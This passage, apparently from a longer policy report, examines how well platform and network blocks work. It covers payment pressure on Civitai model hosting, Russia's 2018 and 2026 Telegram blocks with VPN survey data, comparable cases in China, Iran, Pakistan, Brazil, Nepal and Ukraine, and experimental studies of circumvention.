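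Nobody seems to have repeated that count, but *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) gives some later figures on harmful image models of all kinds. By 31 May 2026, the researchers had found 997 models that were no longer on Civitai but were still available through an archive site, which linked to 3,820 copied model files on Hugging Face. They found only 935 models of real people across eight sites, but they relied on keyword searches and public descriptions, so they would have missed a file with a meaningless name and no description. The low number is therefore weak evidence that the re-uploaded models have gone.

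Their data also show how quickly copying can follow a rule change. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, the archive site received its largest wave of harmful models from Civitai. The number of new harmful models on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. The rules that the payment firms wanted had not much reduced the amount of this material overall.

Other tools can do the same harm. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Someone with one of these tools and a photograph may not need an adapter from Civitai.

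Payment firms had power over Civitai because it sold something. The people who re-uploaded its models gave them away, so payment firms had no account to close and no revenue to withhold. They could press Hugging Face, which sells subscriptions, but the re-uploaded models bring it little or no separate income to cut off. Wang and colleagues traced the 3,820 copies to just 424 accounts. Hugging Face could delete those files itself, but people who had already downloaded them would still have their copies.

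## Network blocking, measured by reachability tests and surveys

Payment firms have little power over a service that takes no money from its users, but every online service needs a connection. A government can order internet providers to block that connection without help from the service's maker, the app stores or the banks. Russia has tried this on Telegram twice. The app doubled its Russian audience during the first attempt, from 2018 to 2020, but lost more than half of its daily audience during the second, in the first half of 2026.

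### How providers block a service

A provider can block a service by name by making the lookup server return a false answer, or none, when a phone looks up the site's numerical address. In February 2026 at least 13 names, including those of YouTube, WhatsApp and Facebook, disappeared from Russia's national lookup system, according to Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*. The removals had little practical effect. Mediazona checked the system against the ten thousand most popular names and reported in *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) that most of the missing ones belonged to sites Russia was already blocking in other ways.

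Blocking by address is cruder, because the provider discards all traffic to a numerical address, whatever it contains. Cloud companies such as Amazon put many customers behind the same address and move customers between addresses. If a messaging app shares an address with 200 businesses, blocking that address cuts off all 200 as well. When the app moves, the provider has to block its new address too, which cuts off the other customers there.

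Deep packet inspection reduces this problem. Equipment on the provider's network looks for traffic patterns typical of a particular app, then slows or cuts those connections, whatever their destination. It makes mistakes because some VPN traffic closely resembles the encrypted traffic of a bank or a company network. Suppose the equipment examines a million connections, of which 50,000 use a VPN. If it catches 92 percent of those and mistakes 1 percent of the others for VPNs, it blocks 46,000 VPN connections and 9,500 ordinary ones.

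In a reachability test, devices inside the country repeatedly try to connect to the blocked service without a VPN. The share of attempts that succeed measures how well the filters work. The tests miss people who get through with a VPN, so estimating how many people have given up the service requires surveys and audience panels, which have their own problems.

### The first attempt on Telegram

A Russian court ordered Telegram blocked on 13 April 2018, after the company refused to give the security service, the FSB, keys for decrypting private messages. The regulator Roskomnadzor began enforcing the order three days later. Telegram kept moving its traffic between addresses at large cloud companies, so Roskomnadzor blocked those companies' addresses in bulk. It soon had 18 million addresses blocked, which Al Jazeera's *Putin vs the Russian Internet* noted was more than the number of Telegram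 users in Russia. The blocking disrupted services from dozens of other companies, including banks, online shops and rival messengers. The Moscow Times' *Telegram Retains Users After Russia’s Ban Amid Internet Chaos* found no sign that Telegram was losing users.

Roskomnadzor had cut its blacklist to about 650,000 addresses by the time it lifted the block on 18 June 2020, according to the analysis site Riddle. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?*, explains that the agency had to stop blocking addresses by the million to avoid paralysing the whole Russian internet. In its official explanation, quoted in Meduza's *Russia unblocks Telegram* (2020), the agency instead praised the readiness of Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, to combat terrorism and extremism.

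Telegram grew from about 15 million to 30 million Russian users during the block, while its worldwide audience also doubled over roughly the same period, from 200 million to 400 million. The block therefore probably made little difference to growth there in either direction, although people often treat the Russian increase as proof that the ban advertised the app.

### New equipment, new rules and a rival app

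In 2018 Roskomnadzor depended on internet providers to apply its blacklist, and many of them had no equipment for inspecting traffic. The "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, requires every provider to install traffic-inspecting filters that only Roskomnadzor controls. Re: Russia dates the main rollout to 2020–2023. Providers are still an enforcement point, but they no longer decide how to carry out a block, and courts have begun fining those whose traffic bypasses the filters.

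Russia's filtering boxes could handle 382 terabits per second in 2025, and the government plans to raise this to 954 by 2030. In March 2026, people in the industry said the boxes could not always handle the traffic, so blocked sites occasionally became reachable again. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) reports that the budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion rubles for filtering.

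Since November 2017, Russian law has required VPN services to block banned sites for their Russian users, and Roskomnadzor can order internet providers to block any service that refuses. Using a VPN is still legal, but Russia banned VPN advertising in 2025, and courts can now treat VPN use as an aggravating circumstance in some crimes.

This time Russia also had a replacement ready, MAX, which VK launched in early 2025. The government requires it to be preinstalled on every phone and tablet sold in Russia, and people need it for the state services portal, according to bne IntelliNews' *Move to block Telegram is a major escalation of Russia's digital crackdown*. A law of December 2025 requires managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to use MAX to communicate with residents. Mediazona also reports threats against students and schoolchildren who refused to install it. The lack of a substitute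 had counted against the American ban on WeChat in court, and Kolomychenko thinks the lack of Russian substitutes is the only reason Russia leaves any foreign platform unblocked.

### The second attempt

Roskomnadzor blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025, restricted both apps in southern regions in October, and began slowing Telegram nationwide in February 2026. By late March, only about one in four attempts to reach Telegram succeeded. In the first ten days of April, the share fell to 5 percent without a VPN, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs*. The block was still uneven. Of the users The Moscow Times interviewed for *Russian Websites Begin Blocking VPN Users as Internet Controls Tighten* (2026), six needed a VPN, but two in the Krasnodar region could still use Telegram normally.

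VPN blocking may have disrupted unrelated services again. On 3 April the apps of several large banks failed, and Moscow metro staff let passengers through free because the turnstiles had stopped accepting cards. A director at the technology firm RTM Group blamed the blocking of VPNs. So did Natalya Kaspersky, a Kremlin supporter and co-founder of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, but she withdrew the criticism later that day after talking to the head of Roskomnadzor. The agency reportedly told Russian media to delete articles that linked the failures to VPN blocking. The cause is unproven. The disruption was much briefer than in 2018.

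The research company Mediascope estimates how many people aged 12 and over open each app on an average day. *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России* (Proskura, 2026) gives Mediascope's June figures. *Russians spend less time online* (www1.ru, 2026) gives the May figures and the changes since January, from which the January figures can be calculated.

| Average daily users in Russia, 2026 | January | May | June |
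|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 79 million | 40.2 million | 35.4 million |
| WhatsApp | 45 million | 25.6 million | 23.6 million |
| MAX | 50 million | 68.6 million | 69 million |

This is a large effect, and it contradicts a common judgment in April, when both Re: Russia and OSW described MAX as a failure. MAX kept its audience in June even though Apple removed it from the App Store that month. Google removed it from its store in July. The service's own figures are higher. It claimed 87 million daily users in June, and Vedomosti's *Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 млн пользователей* (2026) put the number above 90 million in October.

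Opening an app is weak evidence that people have accepted it. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer who keeps MAX on a second phone for messages from clients and uses a VPN to reach friends on WhatsApp. Some government officials do the same, and a few remove the microphone and camera from the phone with MAX. MAX also gained only 19 million daily users while Telegram lost 44 million, and many of the new MAX users probably had both apps. Some people moved to foreign messengers that Russia had not blocked. Meduza reported in July that the Turkish app BiP more than doubled its audience in the second quarter, to 4.3 million a month.

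Telegram's monthly audience fell 21 percent, from almost 96 million early in the year to 75.7 million in June, while its daily audience fell 55 percent. Many people seem to have stopped keeping the app open all day and now make the effort to connect only occasionally. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026) reports a survey result that fits this pattern. In March, 49 percent of people told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they read Telegram news channels at least once a week, compared with 53 percent a year earlier.

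The difference between daily and monthly use matters for downloadable software because someone who wants an open-weight AI model needs a connection only once, to download it. A messenger, by contrast, loses most of its value when people can reach it only occasionally, because their friends stop expecting an answer. If blocking a model host worked about as well as the block on Telegram, it would make casual browsing much less common but would probably stop few people who really wanted a particular file.

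The block also reduced views of pro-government Telegram channels more than views of opposition channels, because opposition readers were more used to VPNs. In the second half of March, pro-government channels lost about 40 percent of their views and opposition channels lost 17 percent. If the aim was to keep Russians away from independent news, the fall in Telegram's total audience overstates how much the block achieved.

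Advertisers barely reacted. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026) reports an average of 1.13 million labelled advertising posts a month on Telegram in the first half of 2026, 2 percent more than in 2025. Russian authorities have allowed advertising there until the end of the year, so this may change quickly.

Analysts disagree about whether a blocked service keeps losing users. Re: Russia says the number of users has usually dropped sharply after each Russian block, then levelled off and sometimes grown again. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, says a service keeps fewer users the longer a block lasts. Figures for early 2026 give Re: Russia some support. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that Telegram's daily audience halved while the audiences of Instagram and Discord,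 which Russia had blocked earlier, grew. This is probably because people who installed a VPN for Telegram could then reach other blocked services too. Telegram's audience was still falling in June.

### Counting VPN users

Roskomnadzor had blocked more than 400 VPN services by mid-January 2026 and 469 by the end of February. Its official target is to block VPNs with 92 percent effectiveness by 2030. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, dismisses this as a vague goal that lets an agency claim it spent its money properly. The percentage could refer to services, connections or users. If it refers to services and 500 existed, Roskomnadzor could meet the target by blocking 460, and everyone could still use the other 40.

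Surveys come closer than download counts to the number of people who use VPNs, although the result depends on the question.

| Pollster and date | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Levada, 2022 | Uses services such as a VPN to reach the internet without restrictions | 23% |
| Levada, March 2025 | Same | 36% |
| Levada, March 2026 | Same | 36% |
| Institute of Social Marketing, 2025 | Has used a VPN at least once | 46% |
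| ACF, March 2026 | Uses a VPN regularly or occasionally | 40% |
| Russian Field, April 2026 | Uses a VPN (people aged 18 to 45 only) | Over 50% |

Levada's series is the best measure of change in VPN use because it repeats the same question. The Levada Center's *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* (2025) reports home interviews with 1,615 adults in March 2025, of whom 20 percent used a VPN regularly and 16 percent sometimes. The combined share had risen by 13 percentage points in a year, far more than the sampling error of about 3 points. Re: Russia attributes the rise to the campaign against YouTube, which Russia began slowing in 2024. Until then, people who wanted blocked news could usually find it on Telegram and had less need of a VPN.

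ACF (2026), the foundation started by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, polled people by telephone and found fewer regular users than Levada had a year earlier (13 percent) but more occasional ones (27 percent). Someone who turns on a VPN twice a week might choose either answer, so the two polls' totals are closer than their shares of regular and occasional users. The Institute of Social Marketing's figure, which comes from the Moscow Times article *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life*, includes anyone who tried a VPN once and gave up. Russian Field's figure for people aged 18 to 45 is a poor estimate for the whole population, because older people use VPNs much less. In Levada's 2025 poll, 62 percent of people under 24 used one.

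VPN use is probably higher than the surveys show, because admitting to it can feel risky. Levada interviews people in their homes, so respondents know that the interviewer has their address as well as their answer. By early 2026 officials were publicly denouncing VPNs, and there was talk of fines for using them. In ACF's poll, 5 percent refused to answer the question about VPN use. Re: Russia raises its own estimate to at least 45 percent of adults to allow for underreporting.

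Fear can also hide a change in VPN use over time. If 40 percent of adults used VPNs in 2025 and one in ten of them concealed it, 36 percent would say yes. If 48 percent used them in 2026 and one in four concealed it, the survey would again show 36 percent. Levada's flat result therefore doesn't prove that use stayed the same while downloads surged. Levada also did its 2026 interviews in March, before Telegram became almost unreachable, so they would miss any later increase.

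Telegram's audience provides a rough check on the surveys. In June its 75.7 million monthly users made up about 61 percent of Russians over 12. If only a small share of connections worked without a VPN or similar tool, many more people must have been using one than the 36 to 40 percent who said they did. Some of them may live where the filters work badly, and Mediascope may count people who open the app and fail to connect. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the survey estimates were too low, or that use of these tools jumped after March.

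Blocking has continued to disrupt VPNs in Russia, but users may have got used to it. Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that ten VPN services told a Russian news outlet they had faced tighter restrictions in a single week after the elections of September 2026. TechRadar's *Kremlin's war on the global web turned VPNs into Russia's new national* (2026) describes focus groups in which people treated their VPN as a regular household bill. They said only drastic penalties, such as prison, or an end to the blocks would make them use it less. Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is, and people who agree to discuss VPNs are probably keener on them than most.

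### Apps that look for VPNs

By spring 2026 the government was trying to enlist the companies whose services Russians need every day. In late March the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told more than twenty large internet companies that by 15 April they must start refusing customers who had a VPN switched on. The companies included the bank Sberbank, the search company Yandex and the online retailers Ozon and Wildberries. A company that disobeyed could lose its tax benefits and its place on the "whitelist" of services that keep working when the authorities shut down mobile internet.

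The ministry sent the companies a manual on how to recognise a VPN, for instance by checking a customer's IP address against lists of foreign and known VPN addresses. Digital rights researchers then examined 30 popular Russian Android apps. RKS Global's *Russian Apps Search for VPNs* (2026) found that 22 checked for a VPN and 19 of those sent the result to the company's servers. Some apps may have already been checking before the ministry's order, since banks commonly use such checks to detect fraud, and the study has no earlier count for comparison.

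When an app blocks people who have a VPN on, the VPN still works, but its owner has to switch it off to buy a train ticket and on again to read messages. That should reduce VPN use among people who don't care much about blocked services. It could also drive customers away from the companies that enforce the rule. Wildberries lost 10 percent of its internet traffic around the time the rule began, according to a Moscow consultancy. Analysts told the newspaper Kommersant that such restrictions reduced activity on the platforms more than they reduced the number of VPN users, Meduza reported.

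The reports sent to company servers may matter more than the refusals. Most customers of a bank or shop are logged in under their real names, so these companies could identify VPN users far more easily than an internet provider could. Identifying individuals is normally the main difficulty in punishing them. Russia has no penalty for ordinary VPN use, but these records would make one much easier to enforce.

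### VPN restrictions in China, Iran and Pakistan

China built its national network with filtering in mind and had large domestic platforms before most of its people came online. VPN providers need a government licence, and police occasionally fine individuals for using unlicensed ones. Re: Russia notes that even China's isolation is incomplete and depends largely on habit and rules of behaviour. Someone whose friends, bank and favourite shops are all on WeChat has little reason to look for a VPN, even if one is easy to find. Russia has had more success copying China's filtering equipment than getting people into the habit of using only domestic platforms, because tens of millions of Russians used foreign apps for years before losing them.

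Iran is a closer match. It blocked Telegram in the spring of 2018, a few weeks after Russia did, when roughly half of Iranians used it. Iranians adopted VPNs on a huge scale, mainly to get back to Telegram, and Re: Russia concludes that the authorities failed to stop them. In 2024 Iran outlawed the use of unlicensed VPNs. It has cut off VPNs effectively only by shutting down nearly all connections to the outside world, as it did during the war with Israel in June 2025. Russia's whitelists also stop most VPNs by blocking almost everything, so no government with a modern economy can easily leave them on.

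Pakistan's restrictions ran into legal and economic obstacles. The government blocked X in February 2024, but the prime minister and other officials kept posting there. It then planned to block every unregistered VPN after 30 November 2024. Software companies and freelancers, who depend on secure connections to foreign clients, objected strongly, and the law ministry advised that the government had no legal power to block the VPNs. The government dropped the plan at the last moment, and X became accessible again in May 2025. Pakistan has few good counts of users, so its experience is better evidence of the legal and economic limits on enforcement than of how people respond to a block.

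### Brazil and X

X met Brazil's demands in less than six weeks, after the country used ordinary blocking with no national filtering system. The dispute began when Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to suspend accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders censorship. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, which left the court with nobody in the country to hold responsible. Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a legal representative and, when it refused, ordered the block on 30 August.

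By then Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet provider, to secure the fines that X owed. Starlink belongs to SpaceX, which Musk also controlled but was then a separate company with other shareholders. Moraes treated X and Starlink as one economic group. This was legally doubtful, but it put pressure on a business that had some 250,000 paying customers in Brazil and needed a licence to serve them. As an internet provider, Starlink also had to follow the blocking order. It told the regulator that it would not block X until its accounts were unfrozen, but gave in within days.

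On 2 September five judges unanimously upheld the block. The fine of 50,000 reais a day for reaching X through a VPN also remained in force, despite a challenge from the national bar association. Moraes had no practical way to fine everyone who did this, and the federal police later concentrated on extreme cases, such as people who used X to spread hate speech or false claims about the coming elections. The fine may still have discouraged others. Many users moved to rival networks instead. Bluesky said it had gained 2.6 million users within days, more than 85 percent of them in Brazil.

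On 18 September X became reachable again for many Brazilians because it had begun routing its traffic through Cloudflare. X now shared addresses with banks and other important services, so providers could not block it by address without blocking those as well. X said the return was unintentional. Shared addresses had also defeated Roskomnadzor in 2018, but in Brazil Cloudflare helped the regulator separate X's traffic from the rest, and the block was working again within about a day. Moraes set a new fine of 5 million reais for each day that X evaded the block.

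Moraes had already taken 18.35 million reais from the frozen bank accounts, about 11 million of it from Starlink, and then unfrozen them. X then named a representative, suspended the user accounts he had ordered blocked, and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to about 28.6 million reais (a little over $5 million). Moraes lifted the block on 8 October.

Nobody can say how much the block contributed to X's decision to comply. X was losing one of its largest audiences to competitors, its owner's other company was losing money, and the fines were growing. Brazil wanted X to obey a court, so the block only had to make staying away worse for X than complying. It did not matter much that a few million people could still reach X through VPNs. Russia has a harder task with Telegram because it wants people to stop using the app for good.

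### Nepal and the political cost

Blocks also reduce support for governments. President Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1 percent in February 2026 to 65.6 percent in April in a state pollster's surveys. Prices and the war contributed, and by most accounts the internet restrictions did too. Only 7 percent of people in ACF's poll supported the ban on Telegram. In April Putin told lawmakers that it was counterproductive to concentrate only on bans. The government then postponed an extra charge on foreign mobile traffic, aimed at VPN users, until after the September elections. By October the ministry was again planning to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users.

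On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because they had missed a deadline to register with the authorities. TikTok and Viber had registered and stayed online. Young people were already using social media to share videos of politicians' children living in luxury, and many saw the block as an attempt to silence them. On 8 September police fired on protesters in Kathmandu and elsewhere, killing at least 19, and the government lifted the block that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as crowds set fire to parliament. More than 70 people died in all.

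The block triggered the protest, but anger about corruption and unemployment had been building for years, and the killings turned the protest into an uprising. Nepal had banned TikTok alone for nine months from November 2023 without comparable unrest. The 2025 order cut off most of the country's main ways of communicating at once, including those families used to call relatives working abroad. Protesters soon chose their preferred interim prime minister in a vote on Discord, one of the 26 platforms the government had blocked.

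## Experiments and natural experiments on blocked services

Telegram lost more than half of its daily Russian audience in the first half of 2026, but Russia was pushing people onto MAX in the same months, so audience counts cannot show how much of the loss the block caused. To measure the effect of a block alone, researchers need a comparison group of similar people unaffected by it. They can create that group at random in an experiment, or use a natural experiment, in which a border, a date or some other accident has already separated the two groups.

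Several of the studies below use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a government blocks a social network on one side of a border, and daily posts there fall from 100 to 50. On the other side, where the network isn't blocked, they fall from 100 to 90. Posts on the blocked side would probably have fallen by 10 anyway, so the estimated effect of the block is a fall of 40. This assumes that posts on both sides would have changed by the same amount without the block. Researchers can check only whether the two sides changed similarly before it.

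### Free access that students did not use

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested whether China's filters were the main thing keeping students away from foreign news. If they were, giving students a free way around the filters should have led many of them to read it. The experiment ran from November 2015 to April 2017 with about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. Chen and Yang set aside 331 who already used tools for reaching blocked sites and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to groups. About two-thirds of these students received a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market, worth $25 a month, and most of that group also received four months of encouragement to read blocked news sites.

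Only 55 percent of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, although this took less than a minute. The others had probably not overlooked the message, because 86 percent of the students who won a free video streaming account at the same time activated it within a week. Active users of the tool who got no encouragement spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

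The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites, which made no visible difference to what students read. For the next two months, Chen and Yang paid students $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes based on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Students who had activated the tool then read that site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. The effect lasted after the payments stopped. Counting those who never activated the tool, students who received encouragement read the site for 3.4 minutes a week more than students who received only access. When the experiment ended, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew the subscription at a discount.

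Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of foreign news until they tried it. They doubt that fear explains the low demand, because such small payments would hardly have overcome it. The students knew the service logged their foreign browsing, which may have deterred some from reading the news. Even so, 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used the service to visit a pornographic site at least once.

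The experiment lifted a block that had been in place for years, so it shows how little most students wanted something they had never had. They might have reacted differently to losing something they used every day. Students at elite universities may also be more curious or busier than other people.

### China's sudden block of Instagram

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected 419,279 public posts from September and October tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone posting from there after the block needed a VPN or a similar tool.

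The average number of people in the sample who posted each day fell 47 percent, from 6,368 to 3,376. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in one day.

People who had installed a VPN to reach Instagram could now reach everything else the government had blocked. On the day of the block, Twitter sign-ups in mainland China rose by more than 600 percent. The protests probably did not cause this increase, because Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong itself. At first the new users mostly followed entertainers and sports accounts, but some soon began to discuss the protests. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also rose sharply, although those figures include readers outside China.

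Blocking Instagram had a drawback for the Chinese government, because it taught many people with little interest in politics how to get past the filters. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People often confuse it with the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people look for it. Instagram lost users in China, so the block did reduce use of the service.

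The 53 percent figure compares the number of people who posted on an average day, so it would be the same whether half of the users left or all of them stayed and posted half as often. The estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram is even rougher, because it depends on guesses about how many users tag their location and how often they post.

The Instagram sample also ends in October 2014, and reports of trouble with VPNs began the next month. Hobbs and Roberts looked for a lasting effect in July 2017, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among Twitter users who mentioned his death, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as in an average week before it. But about six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so they were only about half as likely to mention him as people who had joined in an average week before the block.

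### Ukraine's ban on VKontakte

In May 2017 Ukraine ordered internet providers to block the Russian social network VKontakte, to limit Russian propaganda and surveillance. People could still legally reach it through a VPN. The ban did not apply in Crimea, which Russia had controlled since 2014, so *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (Golovchenko, 2022) compared users there with users in mainland Ukraine living up to 50 kilometres from the Crimean border. Activity in both groups had followed a similar trend before the ban.

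In a 2021 post on The Journal of Politics blog, Golovchenko reports that at least 90 percent of users on the mainland side were still logging on a month or more after the ban. But they posted much less, and posting fell as much among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones. He concludes that the few extra seconds it took to connect through a VPN mattered more than users' politics.

Golovchenko measured posts, so people may have kept reading more than his results suggest. But the comparison may understate the ban's effect on posting. If people in Crimea posted less because their friends on the mainland did, the ban reduced activity on both sides of the border, and comparing the two would miss part of the fall.

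*The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, by Dek, Kononova and Marchenko, covers the whole country and many more people, but has no such clean comparison. According to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019), the study analysed more than 300,000 profiles and found a threefold decline in active users. Those who remained were more closely connected to one another and more hostile to Ukraine. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if casual users left and committed ones stayed. Golovchenko found no such difference in commitment near Crimea, but he classified people by their ties to Russia, while Dek and colleagues looked at ideological posts, so it is unclear whether the most committed users kept using VK longer.

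Many Ukrainians had an alternative to VKontakte. DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* cites an estimate that VKontakte lost 3.7 million Ukrainian users in the two weeks after the announcement, while Facebook gained 2.2 million. These figures don't measure the share who switched, because some of the new Facebook users may have come from elsewhere and some people who left VKontakte already had Facebook accounts.

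### One piracy site or many

British courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 piracy sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied all three rounds with data from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. Almost everyone in Britain was subject to the blocks, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who rarely had, on the reasoning that a block hardly affects someone who never used the site.

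Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80 to 95 percent each time. The rounds differed in where people went next.

| Sites blocked | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | More visits to file-sharing sites | More visits | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fewer visits to storage sites, no fall for file-sharing sites | More visits | More visits |
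| 53 sites, 2014 | Fewer visits | No clear change | More visits |

For the 2014 blocks, Danaher and colleagues had individual records for 24,620 people. They found that for each extra monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites, their later use of paid streaming was about 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Across everyone affected by the 2013 and 2014 blocks, they estimated an increase of 7 to 12 percent.

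Their explanation is that people who lose one piracy site usually know another, but people who lose dozens have to search for a new one, learn to use it and worry about malware, and by then a legal subscription may be less trouble. They also cite earlier research on the storage site Megaupload. When the authorities shut it down, the pirated files themselves disappeared, and film studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. The closure of Kino.to, a German site that only linked to files stored elsewhere, led to new link sites and no increase in legal viewing.

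The British results are less certain than this pattern suggests. Netflix had launched in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block and was much better established by 2014. The later blocks may have moved more people to legal services partly because those services had improved. The 2012 and 2013 data were also averages for ten groups of users, and for some outcomes the groups were already on different trends before the blocks.

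The 2014 averages combine groups with very different results. Visits to paid services rose by 47 percent among people who had hardly used the blocked sites, but by only 19 percent among those who had visited them 10 to 50 times a month. Among the 122 heaviest users, visits more than tripled, so the main estimate may depend a good deal on a small group. However, Danaher and colleagues got similar results when they used other statistical models and when they included only the people they could follow for all seven months.

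Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed in an earlier version of the paper that their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, whose industry had an interest in the findings. Danaher told TorrentFreak for *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. The result for the Pirate Bay block was unhelpful to the film industry, which supports his claim.

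### Friction, habit and substitutes

At first sight these results conflict. Chinese students ignored a free tool, while Chinese Instagram users rushed to install one. Nearly all the Ukrainians Golovchenko followed kept access to VKontakte but used it much less, and British users reacted differently to similar blocks two years apart. A simple rule accounts for most of this. Let V be the value someone gets from the blocked service, S the value of the best substitute they can still reach, and C the cost of getting round the block in money, time and risk. They will get round it if:

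V − S > C

For the Beijing students, C was close to zero, but V was also low because they expected little more from foreign news than from the news they already read. The quizzes raised V by getting the students to try foreign news. For Instagram users, V was high because their friends and followers were there and no Chinese app was a clear substitute. C was low because the government did not punish people for using VPNs. The users who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, as the rule predicts.

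Roberts, in her dissertation *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), uses the word friction for small obstacles like these. Twitter shows how much they can do when people have no habit to protect. China had blocked it since 2009, and Hobbs and Roberts estimate that before the Instagram block only 0.026 percent of mainland internet users tweeted on a given day, compared with 1.7 percent in Hong Kong:

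1.7 ÷ 0.026 ≈ 65

Hong Kong is richer and more international, so the block does not explain the whole gap. But Instagram kept about half of its daily posters under the same filters that left Twitter with very few.

In Ukraine, part of the effort of getting around the ban recurred at every visit. Suppose someone opens VKontakte ten times a day, four times to answer messages and six times out of boredom. If switching on a VPN takes a few seconds, the four visits to answer messages are still worth the effort, but the other six may not be. If the person skips those six, they still count as a user, but their activity falls by 60 percent. Telegram followed a similar pattern in Russia in 2026, when its daily audience fell much more than its monthly audience. Golovchenko expected this kind of outcome in 2022, when he told the University of Copenhagen that a Russian ban on Facebook would very likely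 succeed from the government's point of view.

The British blocks differed in the substitutes they left. After the Pirate Bay block, the best substitute was another piracy site, which was free and almost as good. Blocking dozens of sites made the remaining piracy options worse, so a paid service became the best choice for more people.

One weakness of the rule is that nobody can observe V directly, so it is easy to explain any result afterwards by saying that people must have valued the service a lot or a little. The rule is most convincing where researchers measured attachment before the block, as with Instagram, or changed it themselves, as in Beijing.

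How suddenly a service is blocked may also affect how many users evade the block. Hobbs and Roberts argue that a sudden block interrupts a habit and gives people a reason to learn evasion immediately. China slowed Google down for about four years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have let users leave gradually without looking for a VPN. Habits also fade when people stay away from a service. In *Drivers of Digital Attention*, Aridor (2022) shut off Instagram or YouTube on volunteers' phones, and those who lost Instagram used it less than before after they got it back.

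### When everyone has to leave at once

Aridor's volunteers gave up an app while their friends kept it. A national ban forces friends and creators to move too, which can make the substitutes better. *Measuring Markets* tested this on 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27, when a ban looked increasingly likely. It compared how much they valued other social apps if they alone gave up TikTok and if everyone lost it. They valued the other apps substantially more if everyone lost TikTok, partly because they expected more good material there and partly because other people would be using them.

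In terms of the rule, a ban on a social app can raise S as well as C. Experiments on individuals therefore tend to underestimate how many people would move to a substitute during a ban. This also helps explain MAX's growth in Russia, where the government moved schools and apartment buildings onto the app in groups.

The American TikTok outage of January 2025 let economists study a real collective ban, though a very short one. In an antitrust case against Meta, the company's experts used difference-in-differences to compare Americans with users who still had TikTok. ITIF's *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025) reports that many Americans switched to competing platforms, including Meta's own. This agrees with the longer record from India. In Nepal, where TikTok was unavailable for nine months, people surveyed for *Regulating Social Media* (2025) said they had spent more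 time on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and that their total use of social media had fallen little. That survey relied on memory and had no comparison group.

### The European ban on Russian state media

The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine. Twitter users who had shared their material could switch to other pro-Russian accounts with a click. The ban was sudden, and S should have been nearly as high as V, so the rule predicts that these accounts would take over much of the audience.

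*Censorship in Democracy* (2026) covers the EU's ban on Russian outlets, using 677,780 tweets by 146,633 users in seven European countries, some inside the EU and some outside. After the ban, EU users posted 13.6 percent less pro-Russian material compared with users outside the EU. Among EU users with a connection to the banned outlets, output fell by 21.7 percent. The remaining pro-Russian suppliers neither posted more of this material nor got more engagement.

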